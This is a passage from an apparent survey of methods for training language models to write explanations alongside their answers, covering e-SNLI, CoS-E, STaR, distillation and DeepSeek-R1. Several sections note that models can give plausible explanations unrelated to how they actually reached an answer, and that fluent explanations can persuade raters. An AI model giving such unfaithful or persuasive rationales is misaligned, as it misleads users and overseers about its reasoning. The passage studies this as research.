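Camburu and colleagues built one model that predicts first and two that explain first. In all of them, a network called an encoder turns the premise into a list of numbers u and the hypothesis into a list v. The predict-first model combines u, v, their differences and their products. Its label classifier and its generator both take this combination as input, and the generator also gets the label as its first word. Training minimises the weighted loss given earlier, with a weight α of 0.6 on the label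 term.

The explain-first models have no label term, which amounts to setting α to 0. A separate classifier learns to predict labels from human explanations, and at test time it predicts them from generated explanations. The second explain-first model adds attention, so its generator can use individual words of the premise and hypothesis instead of relying on a summary of each.

| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity | Correct explanations |
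|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none | none |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 10.58 | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 8.95 | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 6.1 | 64.27% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a generator is about the next word of a human explanation. A value of 6.1 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.

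Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with partial credit. The percentages in the last column cover only the pairs that each model labeled correctly. The predict-first model labeled 80 correctly, so its percentage amounts to about 28 points in total. In the test of shortcuts described earlier, the generator that read only hypotheses scored about 7 points, so access to the premise raised the explanation score about fourfold.

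When the predict-first model got a label wrong, its explanation could still be coherent. In one pair, the premise is that three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The correct label is "entailment", but the model predicted "neutral" and wrote that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture". This explanation would reasonably support "neutral" if the men weren't facing the camera.

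Camburu and colleagues argue that a correct label from an explain-first model deserves more trust, because the model is more likely to have found it for the right reasons. This argument has some force, since the label classifier's only input is the explanation. But even with attention, the model's explanations lost more than a third of the marks on pairs it had labeled correctly. In one of these pairs, a doctor and her assistant look through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. The model wrote that a person cannot look at "a medical and a book at the same time", and the classifier correctly output "contradiction".

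That explanation is nonsense, but the phrase "at the same time" is typical of contradictions. The classifier could recognise the label from the phrasing alone, as it often could with human explanations. A shortcut in the hypothesis could therefore determine the label, because the generator would only have to detect the shortcut and write in that label's style.

The same explanation can be correct for two different labels. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A classifier given only this explanation cannot determine which label is right.

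### Do better explanations cost accuracy?

The table seems to show that a model can label well or explain well, but not both. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the e-SNLI paper, called the result "a huge tradeoff". The drop in label accuracy of about 2.3 points is probably real, since accuracy varied by less than half a point across five training runs. The explanation scores are less precise because, with about 80 graded pairs and a single training run, chance could shift a score by around ten points in either direction. That could explain much of the gap between 34.68% and 49.8%, but is too small to explain the gap between 34.68% and 64.27%.

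The models differ in more than the order of their outputs. Camburu and colleagues picked the predict-first model's settings for the best label accuracy on validation data, and the explain-first models' settings for the lowest perplexity, which favors good explanations. A second reviewer for NIPS was surprised that they had selected the predict-first model by its labels alone. The explain-first generators were also larger, and only one of them had attention.

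The cleanest comparison is between the two explain-first models, and it shows no trade-off between label accuracy and explanation quality. Adding attention raised the explanation score by 14 points and label accuracy slightly. Both models probably lose accuracy because they predict the label from a generated sentence, rather than because their explanations are good. A fairer test would add attention to the predict-first model and select it by the quality of its explanations. Camburu and colleagues leave other balances between accuracy and explanation quality to future work.

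### Explanations as extra input

A second network can avoid this loss of information if it also reads the original input. Rajani and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions. They trained GPT, an early language model, on the CoS-E explanations. GPT reads a question and its answer choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and writes an explanation. BERT then reads the question, the explanation and each answer choice, and picks an answer.

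On the first version of CommonsenseQA, which has three choices per question, generated explanations raised BERT's accuracy on validation data from 63.8% to 72.6%. Human explanations raised it to 89.8%, but Rajani and colleagues call that comparison unfair because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers. On the later version, which has five choices, generated explanations reduced test accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7%. In many of the errors, the explanation contained the correct answer but BERT chose another. For example, on a question about where to store spare linens, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place for them, and BERT still got the question wrong.

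To test whether the explanations mattered to BERT, Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that BERT reached without any explanations, so its answers did depend on them. Misleading explanations would not change the answers of a predict-first model, because it chooses the label before it writes the explanation.

Rajani and colleagues also trained GPT in the opposite order, with the answer in the prompt followed by "because", so the explanation could not influence the answer. The two versions often wrote the same explanation, or differed only in word order. People who saw only an explanation correctly guessed the model's answer 42% of the time with either version, compared with a third by chance. With the human explanations, they correctly guessed the annotator's answer 52% of the time.

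### Labels and explanations in one text

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, removed the separate classifier. They started from T5, a language model that handles every task by turning one text into another. When the word "explain" precedes a film review, the training target is a label followed by an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without that word, the target is only the label, so the same model can train on examples with and without explanations. The word-by-word loss covers both the label and the explanation, so there is no α to set.

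For highlights, the model copies out the relevant passages. Narang and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 examples from each dataset and asked whether the explanation supported the model's label. Five people rated each example, and the majority answer was used. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The MultiRC figure in the first column is an F1 score.

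| Dataset | Labels correct | Model's explanations rated good | Human explanations rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3% | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 82.7% | 30% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 99.0% | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 86.6% | 50% | 51% |

The e-SNLI results are further evidence that models need not trade label accuracy for good explanations. The model beat the previous best label accuracy of 91.6%, and most of its explanations satisfied the raters. Narang and colleagues also selected it by label accuracy, as Camburu and colleagues had done with their predict-first model. The poor explanations in 2018 are therefore more likely to have come from the weak generator than from predicting the label first or selecting the model by label accuracy. The explanation scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, though, because a yes-or-no question to crowd workers is a looser test than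 the researchers' own grading.

The model's e-SNLI explanations scored higher than the human ones it had learned from. Narang and colleagues suspect that it picked up superficial features of each dataset, and don't take the high scores as a sign that its explanations are better than people's. The scores may also be high partly because each annotator makes different mistakes, which a model that writes the most probable sentence will tend to leave out.

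On CoS-E, the model answered most questions correctly but gave a good explanation for fewer than a third of them. A model can evidently answer a question correctly and still explain the answer badly if its training data contains bad explanations.

Narang and colleagues' larger model also did better on unfamiliar text. Camburu and colleagues tested their predict-first model on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sentences. For the pairs it labeled correctly, only 1.92% of its explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. Raters accepted 82% of the larger model's MultiNLI explanations. That model had the advantage of training on MultiNLI labels, but its only example explanations came from e-SNLI.

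In this design the label comes first, so the explanation cannot affect it. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reverses the order. Its model takes pictures of a physical field as input and writes a rationale, then a formula for the field. A single word-by-word loss trains it on both. The formula can then depend on the rationale, but the model still has the pictures and may derive the formula directly from them.

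### Several valid explanations for one label

None of these methods controls which of several good explanations the generator writes. Zhao and Vydiswaran designed LIREx to make this choice explicit and to avoid false explanations that support a wrong label.

The LIREx paper compares its system with NILE, an earlier system by Kumar and Talukdar that trains a separate generator for each of the three labels. Each generator writes an explanation supporting its own label, and a final classifier takes the sentence pair and all three explanations as input. In one example, the premise is that families are waiting in line for a ride at an amusement park, and the hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie. NILE's generator for "entailment" wrote "People are waiting to see a movie at an amusement park", which is false but is the kind of sentence it was trained to write.

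LIREx first highlights words in the hypothesis, once for each possible label. A single generator then takes the sentence pair with the highlighted words in brackets and writes an explanation for each set of highlights. Its input doesn't include the label. For the amusement park pair, the highlights for "entailment" led to "People waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie." That explanation supports the correct label, "contradiction", rather than "entailment".

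An ordinary classifier then predicts a label from the sentence pair, and LIREx keeps the explanation for the most probable label. A final classifier predicts the answer from the pair and this explanation. LIREx therefore combines the arrangements, since it predicts a label both before and after choosing an explanation.

LIREx's label accuracy was 91.87%, compared with 91.55% for the same kind of classifier without explanations. Adding explanations lowered NILE's accuracy from 91.49% to 91.12%. Zhao and Vydiswaran also tested giving the final classifier one of the three explanations at random. With LIREx's explanations, accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%. With NILE's, it fell from 91.46% to 85.58%, presumably because many of NILE's explanations supported the wrong label.

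Two annotators checked 100 test examples to see whether the explanation included the information in the highlighted words. LIREx's explanations did in 97% of cases and NILE's in 84%. This comparison favors LIREx, because the annotators compared its explanations with its own highlights and NILE's with human highlights that NILE was never given. The result still shows that highlights give good control over what the generator writes about.

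The explanations contributed little to the final label. The trained classifier still reached 91.07% accuracy without them, and 62.21% with only the explanation. A classifier that can read the original sentences gets most of its accuracy from them. LIREx avoids the loss of accuracy in Camburu and colleagues' explain-first models, but a reader learns less about what determined the label.

### Recent models for images

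Most recent systems fine-tune a large model that can already read, write and often process images. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision, an openly available model with 11 billion parameters, on a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the premise. Fine-tuning raised the model's label accuracy from 44.5% with a prompt alone to 83.3%.

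Its explanations improved much less clearly. Pitta and colleagues compared them with human explanations using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning even when the words differ. The fine-tuned model scored 89.2. The model scored about 87 before fine-tuning, and about 87 again when the researchers replaced every photograph with a black image. Given a black image and the hypothesis "2 basketball players", it described "two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". A model can get a high score by elaborating on the hypothesis, so 89.2 is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model's explanations are based on the photograph.

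### Recent models for medicine

Doctors publish many reports on unusual cases that include their reasoning. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned 14,489 of these reports into questions, each with a diagnosis and the reasons the clinicians gave for it. A language model extracted the reasons as a list, and the model they were about to fine-tune then joined the list into continuous text. Using that model for the second step avoided the risk that a stronger one would add knowledge of its own.

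To measure the result, Wu and colleagues calculated for each case

recall = clinicians' reasons that appear in the model's text / all of the clinicians' reasons

and averaged this over 897 test cases. Another language model decided whether each reason appeared, and a physician agreed with 84 of the 89 decisions he or she checked. The table shows recall and the share of correct diagnoses on a single attempt, before and after fine-tuning.

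| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Diagnoses before | Diagnoses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 45.1% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 32.4% | 48.6% | 17.4% | 24.9% |
| MedReason, 8B | 40.7% | 52.2% | 24.8% | 30.3% |

Diagnoses and explanations both improved in all three models. The comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning, so part of the gain in diagnosis may have come from training on 13,092 solved cases, even without the reasons. Recall also does not account for false statements, and longer texts tended to score higher.

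MedReason is a version of Llama trained on reasoning written by a language model. Before Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it, it made better diagnoses than Llama but mentioned fewer of the clinicians' reasons. Training on another model's reasoning can evidently improve answers without bringing the explanations closer to what doctors would write.

In one case, a patient with psychosis had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. Before fine-tuning, Llama diagnosed "post-liver-transplant psychosis" and covered one of the clinicians' three reasons. After fine-tuning, it correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and covered all three. Its explanation begins "We first considered", a phrasing it learned from reports by people who had considered and rejected other diagnoses. Recall does not measure whether the model did anything similar.

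Clinicians write case reports after the diagnosis, much as e-SNLI workers wrote their explanations after seeing the label. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) instead recorded reasoning as it happened. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to think aloud while reading chest X-rays and to trace the areas they were looking at with a cursor. This produced 103,592 explanations with a median length of 117 words. Each took an average of 6.9 minutes, for a total of nearly 12,000 hours.

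Three other radiologists then rated explanations for 300 X-rays without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human explanations averaged 4.81. The models, which had not been trained on these explanations, scored lower: 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The human explanations were especially strong on factual accuracy and placing findings in the right part of the image. Newer models may well score higher.

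Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on different targets for the same images: the radiologists' reasoning with or without the cursor traces, reasoning written by GPT 5.2, or ordinary radiology reports. This design is better than comparing with an untrained model because it isolates the effect of the target explanations. They report that training on the radiologists' data made the model significantly more accurate at identifying disease, and better at matching its text to the image and expressing uncertainty.

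*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) needs far fewer recordings. It collects some examples of radiologists' reasoning and uses language models to rewrite about 100,000 existing reports in the same style. The resulting texts read as if someone were working toward a conclusion, although their content comes from finished reports. The model is first trained on these texts, then with reinforcement learning that rewards it for listing the right abnormalities. In a study, its explanations increased expert readers' confidence and reduced the time they needed to finish a report.

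*OpenMedReason* (2026) also supports both stages of training and covers many kinds of medical image. Training raised accuracy on questions about images by an average of 21.2%, and judges preferred the trained model's explanations in 93.7% of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning of this kind weakens the link to target explanations. The first stage rewards the chest X-ray model for writing what a radiologist might say. The second bases the reward only on the abnormalities the model lists, so it doesn't penalize a false or irrelevant sentence before a correct list.

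## How many human-written explanations are needed

Few projects could afford to collect half a million explanations for a new task, as Camburu and colleagues did for e-SNLI. They may not need that many, because modern text generators can already write before they are trained on any explanations for the task.

### A few dozen examples

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, tried 48 training examples per task. The four tasks were e-SNLI, the part of ECQA that supports the correct answer, ComVE, in which the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, and SBIC, in which it decides whether a post is offensive. They fine-tuned versions of T5 in three sizes to write a label, the word "because" and an explanation. They also prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with 28 to 45 of the examples.

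Three crowd workers judged whether each explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. The table shows the average scores for only the examples that the model labeled correctly.

| Task | T5, 200 million parameters | T5, 3 billion parameters | GPT-3 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 25.5 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
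| ComVE | 13.8 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC, offensive posts | 21.4 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 64.9 |

The table leaves out inoffensive posts, because their target explanation is always the same sentence. Even the smallest model learned that sentence and scored 94.6.

Having so few examples hurt the explanations much more than the labels. On e-SNLI, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled 87.4% of the pairs correctly, but its explanations scored little more than half as well as people's. T5's original training had included labels for natural language inference, but it had to learn how to explain them mostly from the 48 examples. Larger models did better on every task, so the 2021 scores probably understate what a few dozen examples can achieve now. But *ZARA* (2023), which uses the same four tasks, warns that scoring explanations only for correct answers may overstate their quality.

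With so few examples, each one strongly influences the model's explanations. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) measured how many two-word sequences a model's explanations shared with the examples in its prompt. The similarity score was 0.152, compared with 0.086 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without example explanations. Models also copy mistakes. Given CoS-E explanations as examples, GPT-3 reproduced "rivers flow trough valleys", a misspelled stock phrase from that dataset.

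### Judging explanations instead of writing them

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had GPT-3 write explanations and people judge them. For each dataset, they took 115 training examples with crowd-written explanations and put 8 to 24 of them in each prompt, followed by a new question and its correct answer for GPT-3 to explain. In a second version, the researchers replaced the 115 explanations with careful ones of their own.

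The third version added a filter. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, one by taking the most probable word at every step and four by sampling. Three crowd workers decided whether each explanation was acceptable. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict these decisions from the question, the correct answer and the explanation. For a new question, GPT-3 again wrote five explanations, and the system kept the one this model rated highest.

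Other crowd workers compared GPT-3's explanations for 250 examples with those in the datasets. The first figure in each cell is the share of judgements that favored GPT-3, and the second is the share that favored the crowd-written explanation. The rest were ties.

| Version | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-written examples | 44.8% / 20.3% | 34.4% / 52.7% | 24.8% / 63.6% |
| Researchers' examples | 78.9% / 7.2% | 45.7% / 44.5% | 40.7% / 49.6% |
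| Researchers' examples and filter | 93.5% / 2.9% | 70.1% / 19.9% | 43.2% / 49.9% |

Rewriting 115 examples made a large difference on all three datasets. The filter helped on the first two but hardly at all on e-SNLI, where often none of the candidate explanations was good. All three workers accepted at least one of the five explanations for only about half of the e-SNLI pairs, compared with about 80% of the CommonsenseQA questions. On CommonsenseQA, the filter picked an explanation that all three accepted 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for picking the one to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. A filter trained on about 5,000 judgements, one per explanation instead of three, reached 57.4%.

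These preferences are weaker evidence than they seem. CoS-E's explanations are easy to improve on, and on ECQA with the filter, the workers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (an alpha of 0.05). ECQA explanations also argue against the wrong answers, which the workers often considered too much information. The workers' acceptability judgments correlated with an explanation's grammar (0.31) but hardly with whether it added new information (0.05).

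Fluent explanations can also change what a rater believes. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's arguments for or against an answer. A rater who prefers a model's explanation may therefore have been persuaded by it without checking it.

### Targets from existing models and text

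Distant supervision replaces new annotation with data or models made for another purpose. *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a task in which a model must explain why new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the hypothesis is that a group is having a work meeting, learning that the group is in a conference room makes it more likely.

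Brahman and colleagues collected candidate explanations from several sources. They prompted GPT-2, an early language model, to define words or describe how two phrases were related. They also used a version of GPT-2 trained on a database of everyday facts, a model that predicts the causes and effects of events, and two models trained on e-SNLI explanations. They filtered the candidates with a classifier trained on e-SNLI, which predicted entailment or contradiction from each explanation and the sentences. An explanation scored well if the classifier predicted "entailment" with high confidence for strengthening information, or "contradiction" for weakening information. They used the top 10% as targets, which gave 731,579 training examples.

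Crowd workers judged that only about 9% of these training explanations for strengthening information, and 12% of those for weakening information, explained anything. For the best model trained on them, the figures were 47% and 33%. But nearly all of its successful explanations followed a few templates, such as "[new information] implies [hypothesis]". The model's input also included whether the information strengthened or weakened the hypothesis, so the model only had to fill in a matching template. When models had to predict this as well, at most 8.5% of their explanations succeeded.

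The method also depended on earlier human annotation, since distant supervision reused half a million existing explanations instead of collecting new ones. Explanations from the main e-SNLI model succeeded about 64% of the time, far more often than those from any other source.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RATIONALYST*, looked for explanations in ordinary text, which often leaves reasons unstated. In one of their examples, Harry Potter uses magic outside and is punished, and the unstated reason is that people who break rules get punished. They had Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, insert such reasons into documents and kept those that made the following text easier to predict. For a reason r, the filter computes

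gain(r) = Σ 0.9ᵏ × [log p(next word | earlier text, r) − log p(next word | earlier text)]

where k is 0 for the first word after r, 1 for the second and so on. If r raises the probability of the first word from 0.1 to 0.4, that word adds about 1.39 to the gain. Later words count for less because they are less likely to depend on r.

The filter kept 2.9% of about 853,000 candidate reasons from web pages. Jiang and colleagues kept about 65,000 reasons from a large collection of general text and 14,000 from the training questions of ECQA and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. People wrote a few examples for the prompts and labeled 100 candidates to set the cutoff for the two question datasets. No one checked a sample from the general text. The researchers then trained a model to write reasons and used it to choose among the next steps another model proposed when solving problems. Accuracy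 rose by 2 to 6 points on seven benchmarks, which shows that the reasons help a model predict text, but not that a reader would find them helpful.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a larger model writes the training explanations, so people need to write only enough examples for its prompt. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* used about ten per task. The larger model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the models trained on its explanations were versions of T5 with as few as 220 million.

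The smallest T5, trained with explanations on only 12.5% of e-SNLI, labeled pairs more accurately than the same model trained on all the labels without explanations. The quality of the larger model that wrote the explanations made some difference. On ANLI, a harder inference dataset, accuracy was 43.6% without explanations, 48.2% with explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model and 49.6% with PaLM's.

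These figures measure the quality of the small model's labels, and its explanations may be much worse. Sun and colleagues trained a small T5 on ECQA's human explanations and had people compare its explanations with the originals for 120 questions. The raters found useful background knowledge in about 42% of T5's explanations and 63% of the human ones. So a small model can leave out much of the useful knowledge in the explanations it was trained on, whether a person or another model wrote them.

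### Keeping explanations that lead to correct answers

A model can also produce its own targets. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and ten example explanations for CommonsenseQA. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes an explanation and then an answer for every training question.
2. If the answer is correct, the explanation becomes a target.
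3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. An explanation that now leads to this answer also becomes a target, but without the hint.
4. The original model trains on all the targets, and the trained version writes the next set.

Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from questions it cannot yet answer. In this step the model, like the e-SNLI workers, sees the correct answer before explaining it.

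| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Example explanations in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

With the ten examples and 9,741 questions with answers, GPT-J came close to the 73.0% that GPT-3 reached after fine-tuning on answers.

The filter checks only the answer, so bad explanations can pass. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five choices, a fifth of the guesses are correct, and about 23% of the explanations that pass come from guesses. With two choices, about 43% do. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with yes-or-no questions for this reason. Sampling more varied explanations made the problem worse by producing more correct answers with wrong reasoning.

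Some explanations also passed without explaining anything. A typical one states that the answer must have the property in the question, asserts that one of the choices has it and concludes that this choice is correct. The model may have learned this pattern from the examples in its prompt, one of which has almost the same form. It states that grapes go into a grocery cart before checkout because the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout.

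Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to each rank explanations for ten questions. The workers were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to those from prompting alone than the reverse, and 74% more likely to prefer them to human-written ones. But the human explanations came from CoS-E, and the researchers don't take the result as evidence that their model explains as well as people do.

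### Reasoning learned from rewards

Reasoning models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and some learn to do so without any target explanations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, R1-Zero. The model is prompted to give its reasoning and then an answer, and its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and the output has the right format.

For each question, the model writes 16 outputs. If rᵢ is the reward for output i, training uses

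Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

and makes the words of an output more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four outputs are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. Each correct output then has an Aᵢ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. STaR discards explanations that lead to wrong answers, whereas this method also trains the model away from them.

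The reward does not directly favor long reasoning. But on hard problems, outputs that check a step or try a second approach presumably reach the correct answer more often, so training makes such behavior more common. During training, R1-Zero's outputs grew to hundreds or thousands of words or word fragments, and at one point the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more when going back over its work. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek, which built the model, argues that human examples would have limited it to human ways of reasoning. Still, R1-Zero started from a model trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included many worked solutions.

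The word-by-word loss favors sentences that people wrote for a reader, but R1-Zero's reward doesn't depend on the content of its reasoning. Training makes a reasoning step more likely if it tends to come before correct answers, even if no reader could follow it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek went back to examples, first training its next model, R1, on thousands of passages of reasoning in a conversational style. These included R1-Zero's own reasoning after people had filtered and corrected it, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an analysis of R1. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for using a higher share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective. In a later stage, DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness only in the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as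 little as possible with the reasoning. R1 therefore learned to address a reader mainly in the summary, and whether its reasoning reveals how it reached the answer is a separate question.

Jiang and colleagues suggest the same tension between accuracy and readability. They found their model's reasons easier to understand than those of Quiet-STaR, a related method, and suspect that rewarding Quiet-STaR for correct predictions encouraged shortcuts that people find unintuitive. This is weak evidence because it rests on their own reading of some examples.

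### Human-written and model-written explanations compared

Recent comparisons of human-written and model-written explanations give mixed results. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) gave classifiers explanations as extra input, using 840 pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's best explanations raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and human ones by about 29. On HealthFC, the model-written explanations helped more than the human ones.

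The e-SNLI result arose partly because the researchers told the language models not to hint at the label, while e-SNLI's human explanations usually reveal it through their wording. The HealthFC result is less surprising than it seems, even though medical experts labeled the claims. The human explanations are brief, and the dataset supplies the medical evidence for each claim, so a language model could explain the verdict without expert knowledge.

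*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compared human-written and model-written explanations as prompt examples for an expert classification task. With ten human-written explanations, one model's F1 rose by 18% and another's fell by 24%. Model-written explanations helped more reliably, which the paper attributes to a fixed structure that includes asking what would change the answer. People could follow that structure too, so the difference may be due more to format than to who wrote the explanations.

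Neither study trained a model to reproduce the explanations. Sharma and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, described earlier, is closer to a direct test. In it, radiologists' reasoning made better training targets than GPT 5.2's, because the radiologists had looked at the images and noticed things that the language model tended to miss. Expert annotation therefore seems most worthwhile when experts add information that the model can't get from the input text or its earlier training, and harder to justify when they only summarize evidence already in the text.

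People can also supply the idea and leave the wording to a model. For *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), people explained how an unusual outcome could follow from a scene in a picture, and GPT-4o then made their explanations clearer and more specific. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original human explanations averaged 2.29 for specificity, GPT-4o's own averaged 3.46, and the rewritten human ones averaged 3.63. The human explanations covered a wider range of ideas than GPT-4o's, which the rewriting was meant to preserve. However, in making an explanation more specific, GPT-4o may add a connection that the person never intended.

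Explaining decisions to a particular audience is another reason to involve people, though they may not have to write much. A lender could have staff write about a hundred careful explanations, then ask applicants to judge the explanations a model produces from them. The judges need to come from the intended audience. Wiegreffe and colleagues recruited theirs in five English-speaking countries and warn that other groups may find different explanations acceptable.

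Human-written explanations are most clearly needed for test data. If a language model writes the reference explanations, a high score may only mean that the tested model writes similarly. Test sets are also small. Marasović and colleagues based each plausibility score on about 360 explanations, and even experts could write that many at a manageable cost.

### What a model inherits from another model's explanations

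*Distilling Step-by-Step!* acknowledges that small models inherit the biases of the larger model that taught them. They can also inherit its strengths. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that small models trained on R1's reasoning did better than the same models trained with R1's reward method. If model-written explanations cover a narrower range of ideas, as they did for the unusual scenes, a model trained on them will probably have a narrower range too.

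Training a model on its own explanations has a different drawback. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as a method that puts accuracy first and often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This makes sense because every explanation STaR trains on ends in a correct answer, so the model sees no examples of reasoning that ends in doubt.

The larger model's explanations may also have little to do with its own decisions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could explain the correct answer about equally well whether or not it would have chosen that answer. A small model's explanations may not match its own labels either. The model in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* produces its label and its explanation in separate runs, so it could label the stick pair "neutral" and write an explanation that supports "contradiction".

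## What explanation training does to task accuracy

Training a model to write explanations can change which labels it gives, even when the explanations don't match the labels. There are good reasons to expect this to improve accuracy. The label "positive" doesn't show which words in a long film review matter, so a model trained only on labels needs many more reviews to learn them. An explanation identifies those words directly. It might also make the model less likely to rely on accidental cues, such as the word "empty" in SNLI contradictions.

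Training on explanations could also reduce accuracy. The model has to share its parameters between two tasks, and long explanations can contribute far more to the loss than the label does. If the model must predict the label from its own explanation, it also can't use any information the explanation leaves out. Accuracy rose slightly with TED's reason codes but fell by about two points in the explain-first e-SNLI models.

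### Learning what to be less sure of

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used highlights to train a support vector machine on film reviews. This classifier gives each word a weight and predicts "positive" if the weights of the words in a review add up to more than a certain threshold. Write x for the words in a review, w for the weights, and y for the label, which is +1 or −1. Leaving the threshold aside, ordinary training looks for small weights that satisfy

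y (w · x) ≥ 1

for as many reviews as possible. Zaidan and colleagues added a second condition. For each highlighted passage, they made a copy v of the review without that passage and required

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ µ

The classifier should therefore be at least µ less confident once the evidence is removed. Violating either condition increases the loss but is allowed, so the classifier can still ignore an unhelpful highlight.

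In the earlier film sentence, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb," deleting "the acting is superb" removes only "acting" and "superb" from the classifier's input, because the input records only whether a word occurs, and "the" and "is" also occur in the first half. Apart from a scaling factor, the new condition requires the weights of "acting" and "superb" to add up to at least µ. Training on the label alone would not favor these words over "plot".

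This classifier never outputs an explanation. The highlights only constrain its weights, which is the use that Hase and Bansal call a prior.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlights for only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a text as to label it alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long.

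Zaidan and colleagues suggested that annotators can spend their time better by highlighting than by labeling more examples. Their results give this some support. Accuracy was 89.3% with 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with 1,600 reviews that had only labels, and the two sets would take about equally long to annotate if highlighting doubles the time per review. But the difference is small for a test of 200 reviews.

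By contrast, a much larger study found that explanations improved accuracy less than additional labeled reports did. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* started with 87,252 labeled cancer reports. Adding 96,679 expert highlights as short training examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labeled reports raised it to 90.3%. The paper recommends labeling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, the comparison matches the number of added examples rather than the time needed to produce them, and highlighting 14 words in a report one has already read is probably quicker than reading a new report of nearly 600 words. The study also did not use Zaidan and colleagues' second condition.

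### Why matching human highlights is not the best aim

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied why highlights so often fail to improve accuracy. When they showed a BERT classifier trained on full texts only the passages that people had highlighted, its accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68% to 74%, so the highlights were useful when available. But new texts don't come with highlights, so a selector has to predict them. When they trained a selector with the per-word loss, and a classifier to read its selections, accuracy was only 67.0%.

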